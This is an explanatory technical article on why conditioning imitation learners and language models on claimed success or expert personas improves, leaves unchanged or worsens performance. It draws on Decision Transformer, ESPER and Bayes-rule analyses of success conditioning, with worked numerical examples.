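# When conditioning a language model on claimed success fails to elicit competent behavior

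## Asking an imitator for success

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Users often try to get better answers by writing in their request that the model is an expert or that its answer is correct. This sometimes improves the answer, sometimes changes nothing, and occasionally makes it worse. A similar method is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with actions and the rewards they earn. A program learns to imitate recorded behavior, and a user then asks it for behavior that earned a high score. Researchers know a fair amount about how this method fails, and its failures help predict how the prompts will affect a language model's answers.

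A bare prompt might ask a language model only for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. A second version opens with "You are a senior engineer with twenty years of experience." This is an expert persona, a statement that the writer of the answer has great skill or knowledge. A third version adds "The solution below passed every test" after the request. This is a success claim, a statement that the coming answer is correct, highly rated or better than earlier ones. Neither addition contains any information about medians, such as the rule that a list of even length needs the average of its two middle values, which careless programmers forget. If the extra words improve the code, they do so by changing which of its possible answers the model produces.

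### Imitation with a score attached

In imitation learning, a model is trained on a log of situations and the actions taken in them, and it learns to predict the action from the situation. The log can come from people, other programs or random button-pressing. Whatever produced the log is called the behavior policy. It usually has a mix of good and bad habits, which a plain imitator reproduces. A model trained on the games of a thousand mediocre players will play a mediocre game, because mediocre moves are the accurate prediction.

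The log often holds something else, though, namely how each episode turned out. The return of a recorded sequence of actions is the total score it earned. Return-conditioned imitation feeds that number to the model along with the situation, so that the model learns which actions went with which scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, gave the method its best-known form, using the same kind of neural network as the GPT language models. (Others had tried the idea slightly earlier under the name "upside-down reinforcement learning.")

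They take a fixed log and label every action with its return, the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end of the episode. The log becomes one long sequence that repeats return, situation, action. The network learns to predict each action from what comes before it in the sequence. It therefore models P(action | situation, return) instead of the P(action | situation) that a plain imitator learns.

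When someone uses the model, the return isn't known yet, so the user enters a high target return in its place. The network then predicts the kind of action that accompanied such returns in the log. After each step, the software lowers the target by the reward just received, and the loop repeats. The network never searches for the best action; it only predicts actions, as a plain imitator does, with the target as an extra input.

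"Decision Transformer" uses a small example to show why asking for a high return can work. An agent moves around a graph and loses a point for every step it spends away from a goal node. The model is trained only on random walks, most of which are indirect. But from any given node, a few walks happened to take a short route to the goal, and those have higher returns. When asked for the highest return at each node, the model follows the shortest path, even though none of the walks was generated to find it.

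The same thing happened in a harder test, a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in a third. The agent is rewarded only if it reaches the door with the key. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions. Plain imitation then succeeded 1.6% of the time, no better than acting at random (3.1%). The Decision Transformer, with success as its target, succeeded 94.6% of the time. Discarding the failed episodes and imitating the rest worked just as well, at 95.1%. This suggests that asking for success is roughly the same as asking for imitation of the successful episodes.

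When Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range, the model's scores rose and fell with it. They describe the return as a prompt that selects which "skill" to query. This extra input seems to matter more than the network itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews later work in which a small, ordinary network with the same input matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated robot tasks.

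### From actions to words

In pre-training, the first phase of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has gone through only this phase a base model. A base model is a plain imitator whose log is the written record, and its behavior policy is everyone who contributed to that record, including both competent and confused people.

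*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) explains this in terms of authors. People with differing beliefs and aims write the training text, and a language model is a smoothed copy of what they wrote. Since one person usually writes each document, predicting its text accurately requires some estimate of who is writing. Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author: some believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles, without author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at an article's fifth token (a token is typically a word or part of one). When Andreas set that state to the average for one type, 89% of the output was text of that type.

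A prompt narrows the range of writers that the continuation could come from. The inferred author is the kind of writer that the text so far leads the model to imitate. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, an online essay about Decision Transformers, compares prompting GPT to giving a model a target score in a video game. Without a target, a model that learned from human players mimics typical human play. With a high score as its target, it tries to play like a human who gets a high score, much as GPT samples from the texts that begin with its prompt.

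*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) formalizes success conditioning. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the behavior policy is the base model's own distribution over next tokens. Success means the finished text met a criterion, such as a correct answer or a good rating from a person. Developers already use this idea when they have a model write many answers, keep those that pass a check, and train on them. A success claim is an attempt to get the same effect by adding a sentence to the prompt.

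| Return-conditioned imitation | Prompting a language model | In the median task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Next token | The next fragment of code |
| Behavior policy | The population of authors behind the training text | Everyone who ever posted code for a median |
| Return | A claim of success or skill that accompanies a text | "Works for me" next to somebody's code |
| Target | The wording of the prompt | "The solution below passed every test" |

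The correspondence first fails in the third row. In a Decision Transformer's log, the game computes the return, so every episode has one, the player cannot inflate it, and it always means the same thing. Much of the code on the internet has no accompanying judgment of whether it works. Where someone has written that a solution works, that person may well be its author, who perhaps tried it on a single list of odd length, so the claim carries information about the person who wrote it as well as about the code. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success cannot lower the success rate, but the proof concerns success that really occurred, not a claim that a user types before the model has written any code. A smaller difference is that the Decision Transformer's target changes as rewards come in, whereas a line at the top of a prompt stays the same even after the model has written a bug beneath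 it.

Some training data carry a measured label, a mark of success or skill that comes from a test or rating. A model trained on such data resembles the Decision Transformer much more than a model trained only on people's claims that their own work is good does.

Post-training further weakens the link between a claim of success and the quality of what follows. Most people today use an assistant, which developers make by further training a base model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a company summary, this training promotes answers in which the Assistant is knowledgeable and helpful and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. A base model treats "The solution below passed every test" as part of a document and continues with whatever tends to follow such a line. When a user sends an assistant the same words,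 they describe an answer that does not exist yet, and the model's response depends on what post-training rewarded. If that training already pushed the model toward careful code under any prompt, adding the claim makes little difference.

It is unclear how much of the author picture survives post-training. Marks and colleagues think most of it does. In their view, post-training refines one character but leaves the machinery that simulates characters in place, so context can still change how that character behaves. They say they are unsure how complete this account is. A finding about base models is therefore a reason to expect similar behavior from an assistant, but that expectation still needs to be tested on assistants.

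### Better, the same or worse

Adding a persona or claim to a prompt can raise performance, lower it or leave it unchanged, compared with the bare prompt on the same tasks and with the same scoring. "Harm" here means only a lower score. All three outcomes occur even in return-conditioned imitation, where the labels are accurate.

Asking for success clearly helps on the key-and-door task, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, whether it helped depended on the training log. One log came from a single controller of middling skill, and another added an equal amount of data from an expert. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, the Decision Transformer trained on the mixed log scored 108.1 on a walking task, against 36.6 for plain imitation. With the middling controller's log alone, the scores were 74.0 and 77.3. On a running task, they were 86.8 and 59.9 with the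 mixed log, and 42.6 and 43.1 with the other. These results suggest that a high target helps when the log contains distinctly better behavior to select, and that a single controller's log contains little of it.

Conditioning on high returns can do worse than plain imitation, as in Rawat's simulation of a shop that sets prices for perishable stock. The log came from a sensible pricing rule with some random prices mixed in. When most of the logged prices came from the rule, plain imitation and the two return-conditioned models all earned between 96% and 97% of the best attainable return. When Rawat made 90% of the logged choices random, plain imitation stayed at 95% or above, because the most common price in each situation was still the sensible one, but the return-conditioned models fell to 86%. Rawat attributes the drop to a scarcity of data matching the requested target. Customer demand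 was also partly random, so some high returns in the log were due more to luck than to the price.

Prompts have been able to make language models' answers more or less truthful since at least the GPT-3 period. Andreas recounts a test on questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included truthful samples raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories cut it below 20%. Because the first prompt combined the persona with truthful samples, the gain can't be attributed to the persona alone.

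The same model showed different amounts of its ability during that test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how the two can differ with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. A base model can resemble the anxious student. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a base model that cannot produce the answer format a test requires may still reveal the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

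We can infer little from an error alone. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may have believed it too. A better prompt can fix the error only if the author knew better. Similarly, the model may omit the even-length case from the median function because the author it infers is careless, or because no author it can imitate would get it right.

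Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes elicitation, which makes behavior that a model can already reach more reliable, from creation, which extends what it can reach. The paper makes this distinction for training methods, but it fits prompts well. A success claim doesn't change the model's parameters or add facts about the task, so it can only elicit. Return-conditioned imitation has a similar limit. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026), Brun and Sun prove for a broad class of problems that repeating the procedure, with each round starting from the improved policy, converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy already took.

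In practice, evaluators use the word "elicitation" more broadly. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes techniques such as giving a model tools like a Python interpreter, choosing the best of several candidate answers, and having copies of a model criticize one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. One reason to expect less from a success claim is that it gives the model only a sentence about quality, while most of these techniques give it a tool, another attempt or a critic.

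This matters most when evaluators want to know the most a model can do, for instance when judging whether it is dangerous. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a statement about a model's capabilities that doesn't explain how testers elicited them is a statement about a testing configuration. If a success claim reliably raises the score on the median task and others like it, the model already had the ability and the bare prompt failed to elicit it. An unchanged score is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, may have already shown all of it, or may have ignored the claim. A drop is not evidence against the ability, since the same model did better without the claim.

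## How conditioning on success changes behavior

Suppose a model writes the median function 100 times from the bare prompt. Twenty attempts start by checking whether the list has an even length, and 14 of those are correct. The other 80 start some other way, and 16 of those are correct. The check therefore begins 20% of all attempts, but 14 of the 30 correct ones, or 47%. A model that imitated only the correct attempts would start with the check 47% of the time.

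This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information. For actions, the rule is:

P(action | situation, success) = P(action | situation) × P(success | situation, action) / P(success | situation)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the behavior policy takes the action (20% for the check). The second is how often success followed when the policy took that action in that situation and then continued as usual (70%). The divisor is the overall success rate from that situation (30%), which is the average of the second factor over the actions the policy might take there. Conditioning on success therefore makes an action more likely if it succeeds more often than average and less likely if it succeeds less often. The check succeeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as often as the average opening, so its probability grows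 by the same multiple.

Conditioning on success weights each action by how often success follows when the behavior policy carries on as usual. An opening that would be excellent for an expert therefore gets little credit if the policy usually botches the next step. An action that had zero probability before conditioning still has zero probability afterward, however good it would have been.

### How large the improvement is

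Russo illustrates the rule's main weakness with a two-armed bandit, a problem with a single choice between two options, or "arms," that each succeed with their own probability. Arm 1 succeeds 49.5% of the time and arm 2 succeeds 50.5% of the time. The behavior policy picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Arm 1 accounts for 49.5% of its successes and arm 2 for 50.5%, and the new policy picks the arms with those probabilities. This raises the success rate to 0.495² + 0.505², or 50.005%.

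Always choosing arm 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning on success has closed 1% of the gap. An ordinary learning method with enough data would find the better arm and keep choosing it. The conditioned policy only chooses each arm as often as it appears among past successes, which is nearly half the time because both arms succeed about equally often.

Russo uses a quantity called action-influence to measure how much the choice of action affects success. It is the squared coefficient of variation of the actions' success rates in a given situation, which means their standard deviation divided by their average, then squared, weighting each action by how often the behavior policy takes it. In the bandit, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the average is 0.5, so action-influence is only 0.01², or 0.0001. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action or when all of its actions succeed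 equally often.

Action-influence exactly equals the relative improvement in success rate. If q is an action's success rate and m is the average of q under the old policy, conditioning multiplies each action's probability by q/m, so the new success rate is the old policy's average of q²/m. The average of q² is m² plus the variance of q, which makes the new success rate m × (1 + variance/m²), where variance/m² is the action-influence. In the bandit, this gives 0.5 × 1.0001 = 0.50005, as before.

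The same number measures how much the policy has changed. The chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two policies, takes the ratio of new to old probability for each action, subtracts one, squares the result and averages over the old policy's actions. Since that ratio is q/m, the divergence is also variance/m². Relative improvement, size of policy change and action-influence are therefore equal, and Russo proves that this holds at every state, meaning every situation in which the policy must choose an action.

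When an episode has many steps, "improvement" in this identity means the gain from using the new policy for the next choice only and the old policy for everything after it. In the median example, changing only the opening makes the check appear 47% of the time and raises the success rate from 30% to 43%, even though the model still completes the function in its usual way. Using the new policy at later steps too can't reduce this gain, so at each state the full relative gain is at least the action-influence. The action-influence is a squared quantity and can't be negative, which is why exact conditioning on true success never lowers the success rate.

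This guarantee applies when success means one fixed thing and the label used in training is the same as the goal. Russo also shows that it can fail when true success is replaced with a stand-in, such as a score above some threshold. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied methods that label each recorded episode with whatever outcome it reached and then imitate it. They found that existing methods of this kind do not necessarily improve the policy, though a simple modification guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

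The identity is useful to developers who train a model on its own successful answers. If the training achieves exact conditioning and has barely changed the model's next-token probabilities, it has barely improved the model. Measuring that change requires only the original and new models and the successful answers already collected, whereas testing the new model directly means generating and grading fresh answers, which can take a lot of work.

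The same diagnostic doesn't work for prompts, because a success claim may change a model's output a lot for reasons unrelated to success, for example by making it write in the style of a textbook. Change equals improvement only when success itself causes the change.

### Why rare actions stay rare

Many reinforcement learning methods limit how far a new policy may move from the old one in a single update, because their estimates of what works come from the old policy's experience and become unreliable for policies that differ greatly from it. The range of allowed policies is called a trust region.

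Russo proves that success conditioning exactly solves a problem of this type, even though it involves no explicit optimization. Among all policies within a certain distance of the behavior policy, the success-conditioned policy has the largest first-order improvement. First-order improvement is how much better the new policy's choices are in the situations the old policy visits, ignoring that the new policy may end up in different ones. The distance is the chi-squared divergence summed over situations, each weighted by how often successful episodes pass through it. The limit on the distance is the action-influence, summed with the same weights. The data therefore determine the limit, whereas a developer chooses it in TRPO and PPO, the best-known trust-region methods.

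Using the chi-squared divergence as the distance makes the method conservative. This divergence can also be written as the sum over actions of (new − old)²/old. Because each term is divided by the old probability, adding probability to an action the old policy rarely took increases the divergence more than adding the same amount to a common one. Russo compares this with the forward KL divergence, another common distance. For a fixed limit on the divergence and a rare action with old probability δ, the highest new probability is on the order of √δ under chi-squared and 1/log(1/δ) under forward KL. If the old policy took the action once in 10,000 times, these are about 1% and 11%, ignoring constants.

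Bayes' rule limits how much conditioning on success can change a model's behavior. An action can succeed at most 100% of the time, so conditioning can multiply its probability by at most 1/P(success). Suppose the model writes a correct function 30% of the time and has an unusual approach that always works, but takes it only once in 1,000 attempts. After conditioning, it takes that approach once in 300 attempts.

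Repeating the procedure improves the policy further, but slowly. Brun and Sun proved that repetition converges and also studied how many rounds it needs. In a problem with a single choice, each round multiplies every option's probability by its success rate and rescales. Under that rule, the better arm in the bandit takes about 230 rounds to reach 99% probability, whereas choosing the arm with the higher success rate takes one step. For problems with many steps, their upper bound on the number of rounds can be far larger. They suggest that the slowness can be a strength, since the policy never changes drastically between rounds.

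### Why text is a special case

Chance limited the gain in the bandit because both arms sometimes fail. Even a policy that had learned everything about them would fail almost half the time. In text generation, chance doesn't affect the result of choosing a token, which is always the old text plus that token. If correctness depends only on the finished text, the model's own choices determine whether it succeeds.

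Exact conditioning is much more powerful for text generation than in a world with chance. Russo points out that successful episodes in such a world contain luck as well as good actions, and a policy can imitate the actions but cannot recreate the luck. Text generation doesn't depend on this kind of luck, so a model that chose each token with exactly the conditioned probabilities would produce only the successful texts, in their original proportions.

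For example, a model might answer a question correctly 30% of the time. If we treat each complete answer as a single action, correct answers succeed with probability 1 and wrong ones with probability 0. The average is 0.3, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and action-influence is 0.21/0.3² = 7/3. Conditioning on success therefore raises accuracy to 0.3 × (1 + 7/3) = 1, or 100%. In the median example, conditioning the opening raised accuracy from 30% to 43%, and conditioning every later token as well would raise it to 100%.

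The result holds for any starting accuracy above zero, but it depends on P(success | situation, action), which in this example is 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one. To use the formula, the model would therefore have to identify the correct answers. If it writes the answer token by token, it would also have to compute, for each possible next token, the probability that the finished text will be correct.

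### The cost of exact conditioning

If a separate check can recognize correct answers, one can condition on success exactly by sampling answers from the model until one passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that the accepted answers follow exactly the model's distribution conditioned on passing the check. This takes 3.3 attempts on average when the model is 30% accurate, and 1,000 when it is 0.1% accurate. The model only supplies candidates, so all the information about correctness comes from the check.

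Kim and colleagues prove that even a better-trained model can't, in general, skip the check and write from the conditioned distribution directly unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They consider a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a guess at its solution. The guess is easy to check. But conditioning on a correct guess leaves only solvable puzzles, so a model writing one token at a time would have to determine whether a puzzle has a solution by the time it finished writing the puzzle. A model that could do this efficiently would solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

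This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that conditioning on a correct median function is hard. But Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that the difficulty arises even with simple requirements. An exact method needs the probability that each partial text will go on to meet the requirement, which means summing over an enormous number of possible endings. They prove that this is intractable in general, even if the only requirement is that the text end after a fixed number of tokens. They connect this to language models often missing by one syllable when asked for a twelve-syllable line.

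The same paper notes that conditioning on how a text begins takes no extra computation, since the model just continues from that beginning. A prompt that opens with "The solution below passed every test" therefore conditions the model on the presence of that sentence. The user wanted to condition on the code passing, which depends on how the text ends. The two are equivalent only if that sentence reliably preceded working code in the training data and the model learned to tell what working code looks like while writing it.

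*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) supplies the missing factor with a separately trained predictor, which reads an unfinished text and estimates whether the finished text will have some property. The system uses these estimates to adjust the language model's next-token probabilities, much as Bayes' rule prescribes. This improved the completion of rhymed couplets, control of a text's topic, and formality in translation. Judging from half a function whether the whole will be correct is presumably much harder than judging formality, which is often clear from half a sentence.

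### When recognition is imperfect

Most models are probably somewhere between perfect recognition and none. For example, the 30% model might associate success with right answers at a strength of 0.8 and with wrong answers at 0.4. (These numbers are illustrative, not measured.) Right answers then get a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and wrong answers get 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Right answers make up 0.24 of a total of 0.52, so accuracy rises to 46%. If the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and uses 0.8 for both, the weights are 0.24 and 0.56, and accuracy stays at 30%.

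Only the ratio of the two strengths matters. Strengths of 0.08 and 0.04 would also give 46%, so a model that associates everything only weakly with success isn't at a disadvantage. Russo gives a general formula for labels that differ from true success, in which the gain depends on how sharply the label separates actions and how well it correlates with the real goal. The formula gives the same 16-point rise here.

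The table repeats the calculation for other ratios and adds a model that starts at 1%.

| Strength for right answers ÷ strength for wrong answers | Accuracy, starting from 30% | Accuracy, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 46% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 5% |
| 20 | 90% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% |

A true label of success helps only to the extent that the model can recognize success. On hard tasks, the model must distinguish right answers from wrong ones much more accurately, because wrong answers are so common that mistaking even a small share of them for successes would outweigh the right ones. The label would lower accuracy if the model associated claims of success more with wrong answers than with right ones, which can happen if such claims are unreliable.

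### How well models recognize their own right answers

Researchers have measured this ability mostly by having a model judge answers after it has written them. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. This matches the calculation above. For a model with 30% accuracy, a judge that accepted 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would have a verifier gain of 16 points.

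In tests of 37 models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to science questions, models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging those of unrelated models. More accurate models did not gain more from judging themselves, and they tended to accept more of their own errors. Judging answers helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on the others.

Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A second round of judging adds little when a model has already used its ability to recognize errors, and a success claim would add little for the same reason.

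Models also seem to have particular trouble recognizing their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models, after adjustment for each judge's overall leniency. Part of the reason may be that if false information leads a model to a wrong answer, it will probably also affect how the model judges that answer.

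Some models come close to the case of no recognition at all. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models judge individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the great majority of steps correct, regardless of which model had written them. A judge like this accepts nearly all the right steps but also most of the wrong ones. Earlier models could be uninformative in a different way. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) asked models, without giving them examples, whether their own answers were true, and the models typically gave probabilities near 50%.

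In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models were better at verifying a fact than producing it only when their exposure to it in training fell within a certain range.

Even so, models do make some errors that they can recognize. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even frontier models can give a high probability to an answer and then judge it incorrect. Comparing a model's ability to generate answers with its ability to judge them takes some care, because a model may rarely write a correct answer just because that answer is unusual. For example, it will seldom write "oganesson" when asked for an example of a noble gas.

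To correct for this, they compare the model's probability of writing an answer when a user requests a correct one with its probability of writing the same answer when a user requests an incorrect one. They show that, for an idealized consistent reasoner, the ratio of these probabilities should roughly track the odds the reasoner would give that the answer is right. Training real models toward this relation improved how well their writing probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, by up to 7.3 percentage points over the best earlier method. So models have some ability to recognize right answers that they don't use when writing. Training can put part of it to use, but it's less clear that a sentence in a prompt can.

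Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, tested something close to this. They had a small base model answer mathematics problems, had another model comment on the answers, and trained the base model to predict each answer from the problem and the comment. A user could then enter a favorable comment before the model answered. They derived the same Bayes formula for this setting and noted that one can't sample from it directly because the comment depends on the whole answer, so their trained model approximates it.

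On a standard set of 500 problems, the base model scored 63.8%. The trained model scored 68.5% with a favorable comment and 17.1% with a very unfavorable one. It had clearly learned what the comments meant, but asking for success raised its score less than five points above the base model's, while exact conditioning on correctness would have brought it close to 100%. Training only on the correct answers did about as well, at 69.2%. Learning to imitate correct answers evidently doesn't teach a small model to recognize them on new problems.

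Small errors in imitation can produce such a shortfall. For text, Russo proves that an imperfect imitator's success rate differs from that of exact conditioning by at most the square root of half the imitator's excess prediction loss, summed over the whole answer. A total excess of 0.2 nats over an answer of several hundred tokens is a tiny error per token, but the bound allows a shortfall of up to 32 percentage points.

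Luo and colleagues also gave the comments to the ordinary chat version of the same model, which had not been trained on them. The prompt told the model to expect its answer to receive the comment that followed, so the favorable comment was effectively a claim of success. The claim had essentially no effect on these problems, with the model scoring 76.2% with the favorable comment and 77.4% with the very unfavorable one. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which used only answers that had passed verification.

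## Success that came from luck

Exact conditioning on true success never lowers the success rate. But people who use return-conditioned imitation usually ask for a particular score, and when that score came from a gamble that happened to succeed, the imitator copies the gamble.

### A gamble that passes for a good choice

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a one-move game with three actions. The first action is safe and always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble, with an average of −5. The log comes from a player who picks each action a third of the time.

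Suppose the log has 300 episodes, 100 for each action. The safe action earned 1 in all 100 of its episodes, the second action earned 1 in 50, and the third action never pays exactly 1. Of the 150 episodes with a return of 1, 100 therefore used the safe action and 50 used the second, which is a gamble. An imitator with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, compared with 1 for always taking the safe action.

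This still beats plain imitation of the random player, which averages about −2.17. Other targets give worse results. No other action can yield the third action's winning prize, so an imitator that targets this prize takes the third action every time and loses 5 on average.

A larger log doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. The imitator has correctly learned which actions went with a return of 1. It also needs the gamble's loss rate, but that information is in the 50 losing episodes, which conditioning discards. In the remaining episodes, the gamble always wins, and no player could produce such a log in the real game. Rawat still cites the game in 2026 as a failure that infinite data would not fix.

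Paster and colleagues then tested the Decision Transformer, Conservative Q-Learning, and their own method, ESPER, on this game and two harder ones. Conservative Q-Learning is a value-based method, which estimates the average future return of each action and prefers actions with high estimates. It is called conservative because it gives low estimates to actions that rarely appear in the log.

One of the harder games was Connect Four, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The opponent played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. The first player can force a win with perfect play, but can also try to stack four pieces in that column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Half of the log came from a strong player and half from one that only stacked pieces in that column. The other game was a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which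 new tiles appear at random places. A player scored 1 point for building a tile worth 128, and the log mixed random play with a trained expert's.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8, or at most 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best average scores. For the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, the paper's results table lists 0.8, but its text puts the method's limit at 0.2 (winning about 60% of games). A rerun with a simpler network scored 0.24, so the lower figure seems more likely. In 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, while ESPER came closer to its targets as the data grew.

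Earlier tests had mostly missed the problem because they used simulated robots and Atari games, where the same action in the same situation nearly always has the same result. On the robot tasks, ESPER and the Decision Transformer scored about the same overall.

### Taking the luck out of the label

ESPER labels each episode with the average return of episodes that show the same behavior, instead of the episode's own return.

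First, a network sorts the episodes into groups, guided by two other networks. One predicts the player's actions from the situation and the group, and training favors groupings that improve these predictions, so the groups have to reflect behavior. The other predicts what the game will do next, and training penalizes groupings that improve its predictions. If a group contained only winning gambles, the second network could predict a win from the group label, so the penalty pushes winning and losing gambles into the same group.

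Second, ESPER computes the average return of each group. Third, it trains an ordinary return-conditioned imitator with these averages as labels. In the gambling game, the groups are ideally the three actions, with labels 1, −2.5 and −5. A gamble that paid 1 is now labeled −2.5, so a target of 1 matches only the safe action.

A theorem explains why this works. Suppose an imitator has learned the log's conditional action probabilities exactly. It can then reach a target every time if and only if, throughout the log,

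P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, target reached),

where the history includes every situation and action so far. In other words, learning that an episode reached the target must not help predict what the environment did. The gambling game violates this condition. Once the player has chosen the second action, the chance of winning is 50%, but it is 100% in episodes with a return of 1. ESPER's label of −2.5 leaves it at 50%. (An earlier version of the theorem considered only the current situation and action, until other researchers found a counterexample.)

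Paster and colleagues also trained several versions of ESPER with different settings on the gambling game. The versions whose labels helped predict the game's next move scored worse, as the theorem implies. The method needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its results can depend heavily on the training settings.

### How much chance is too much

Few environments are perfectly predictable, so it matters how quickly the method degrades as chance enters. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove a bound for environments that are nearly deterministic:

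target − average return earned ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

H is the number of steps in an episode, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. ε is the largest chance, at any step, that the reward or next situation differs from the usual one. α is the coverage, the share of the behavior policy's episodes that earn the target. The bound assumes unlimited data and a target that falls by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer. If rewards and next situations never differ from the usual ones, ε is 0 and the imitator earns its target.

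In a ten-step task with a surprise at one step in 1,000, if one episode in ten reaches the target, the imitator falls short by at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 points. If only one episode in 100 reaches the target, the bound is 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because the maximum return is 10. About one episode in 100 contains a surprise, so luck could account for every success at the harder target, but only about a tenth of those at the easier one.

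Two small examples show that these failures occur. Each has a single choice between two actions, and I set ε to 0.05 in both.

 

In the first example, the behavior policy takes two actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 0.95, and the second gives 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever gives 1, so an imitator with a target of 1 always chooses it and averages 0.05, whereas plain imitation would average 0.5. Lowering the target to 0.95 fixes this, because only the first action gives exactly that reward, but the user has to know what reward is reliably achievable.

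In the second example, no target makes the imitator choose well. The good action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and the bad action with probability 0.05, but the behavior policy takes the good action only 5% of the time and the bad one 95%. Good choices and lucky bad ones are therefore equally common among the successes (0.05 × 0.95 each). With a target of 1, the imitator picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.95. The only other possible target is 0, which makes the imitator take the bad action almost every time.

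In the first example, asking for the highest return does much worse than plain imitation. In the second, plain imitation averages only 0.095, so asking for success helps a great deal, though it still falls short of the best policy.

### How high to set the bar

Developers often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds some threshold, instead of asking for an exact return. Russo compares this with a labeling rule that preserves the original goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the rule uses each episode's return as its probability of counting as a success, so an episode with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance. The success rate then equals the average return, and the guarantee against harm applies.

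A threshold has no such guarantee, but it can work better. Russo's example has 100 arms, which the behavior policy picks equally often. Ninety-nine are volatile, with an average reward of 0.5 and most rewards near 0 or 1. The last arm is steady, with most rewards close to its average of 0.9. As the threshold rises, the improvement first grows well beyond what the goal-preserving labels achieve, then shrinks and turns negative.

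The table shows a simplified version in which all the volatile arms have the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5). The steady arm has Beta(18, 2), as in Russo's example. Before conditioning, the policy picks the steady arm 1% of the time.

| What counts as success | Volatile arm succeeds | Steady arm succeeds | Conditioned policy picks the steady arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-preserving labels | 50% | 90% | 1.8% |
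| Reward above 0.5 | 50% | almost 100% | 2.0% |
| Reward above 0.8 | 30% | 92% | 3.0% |
| Reward above 0.9 | 20% | 58% | 2.8% |
| Reward above 0.95 | 14% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Reward above 0.99 | 6% | 2% | 0.2% |

A threshold of 0.8 helps because the steady arm nearly always passes it and the volatile arms usually don't. A threshold of 0.99 hurts because a volatile arm sometimes reaches it and the steady arm almost never does.

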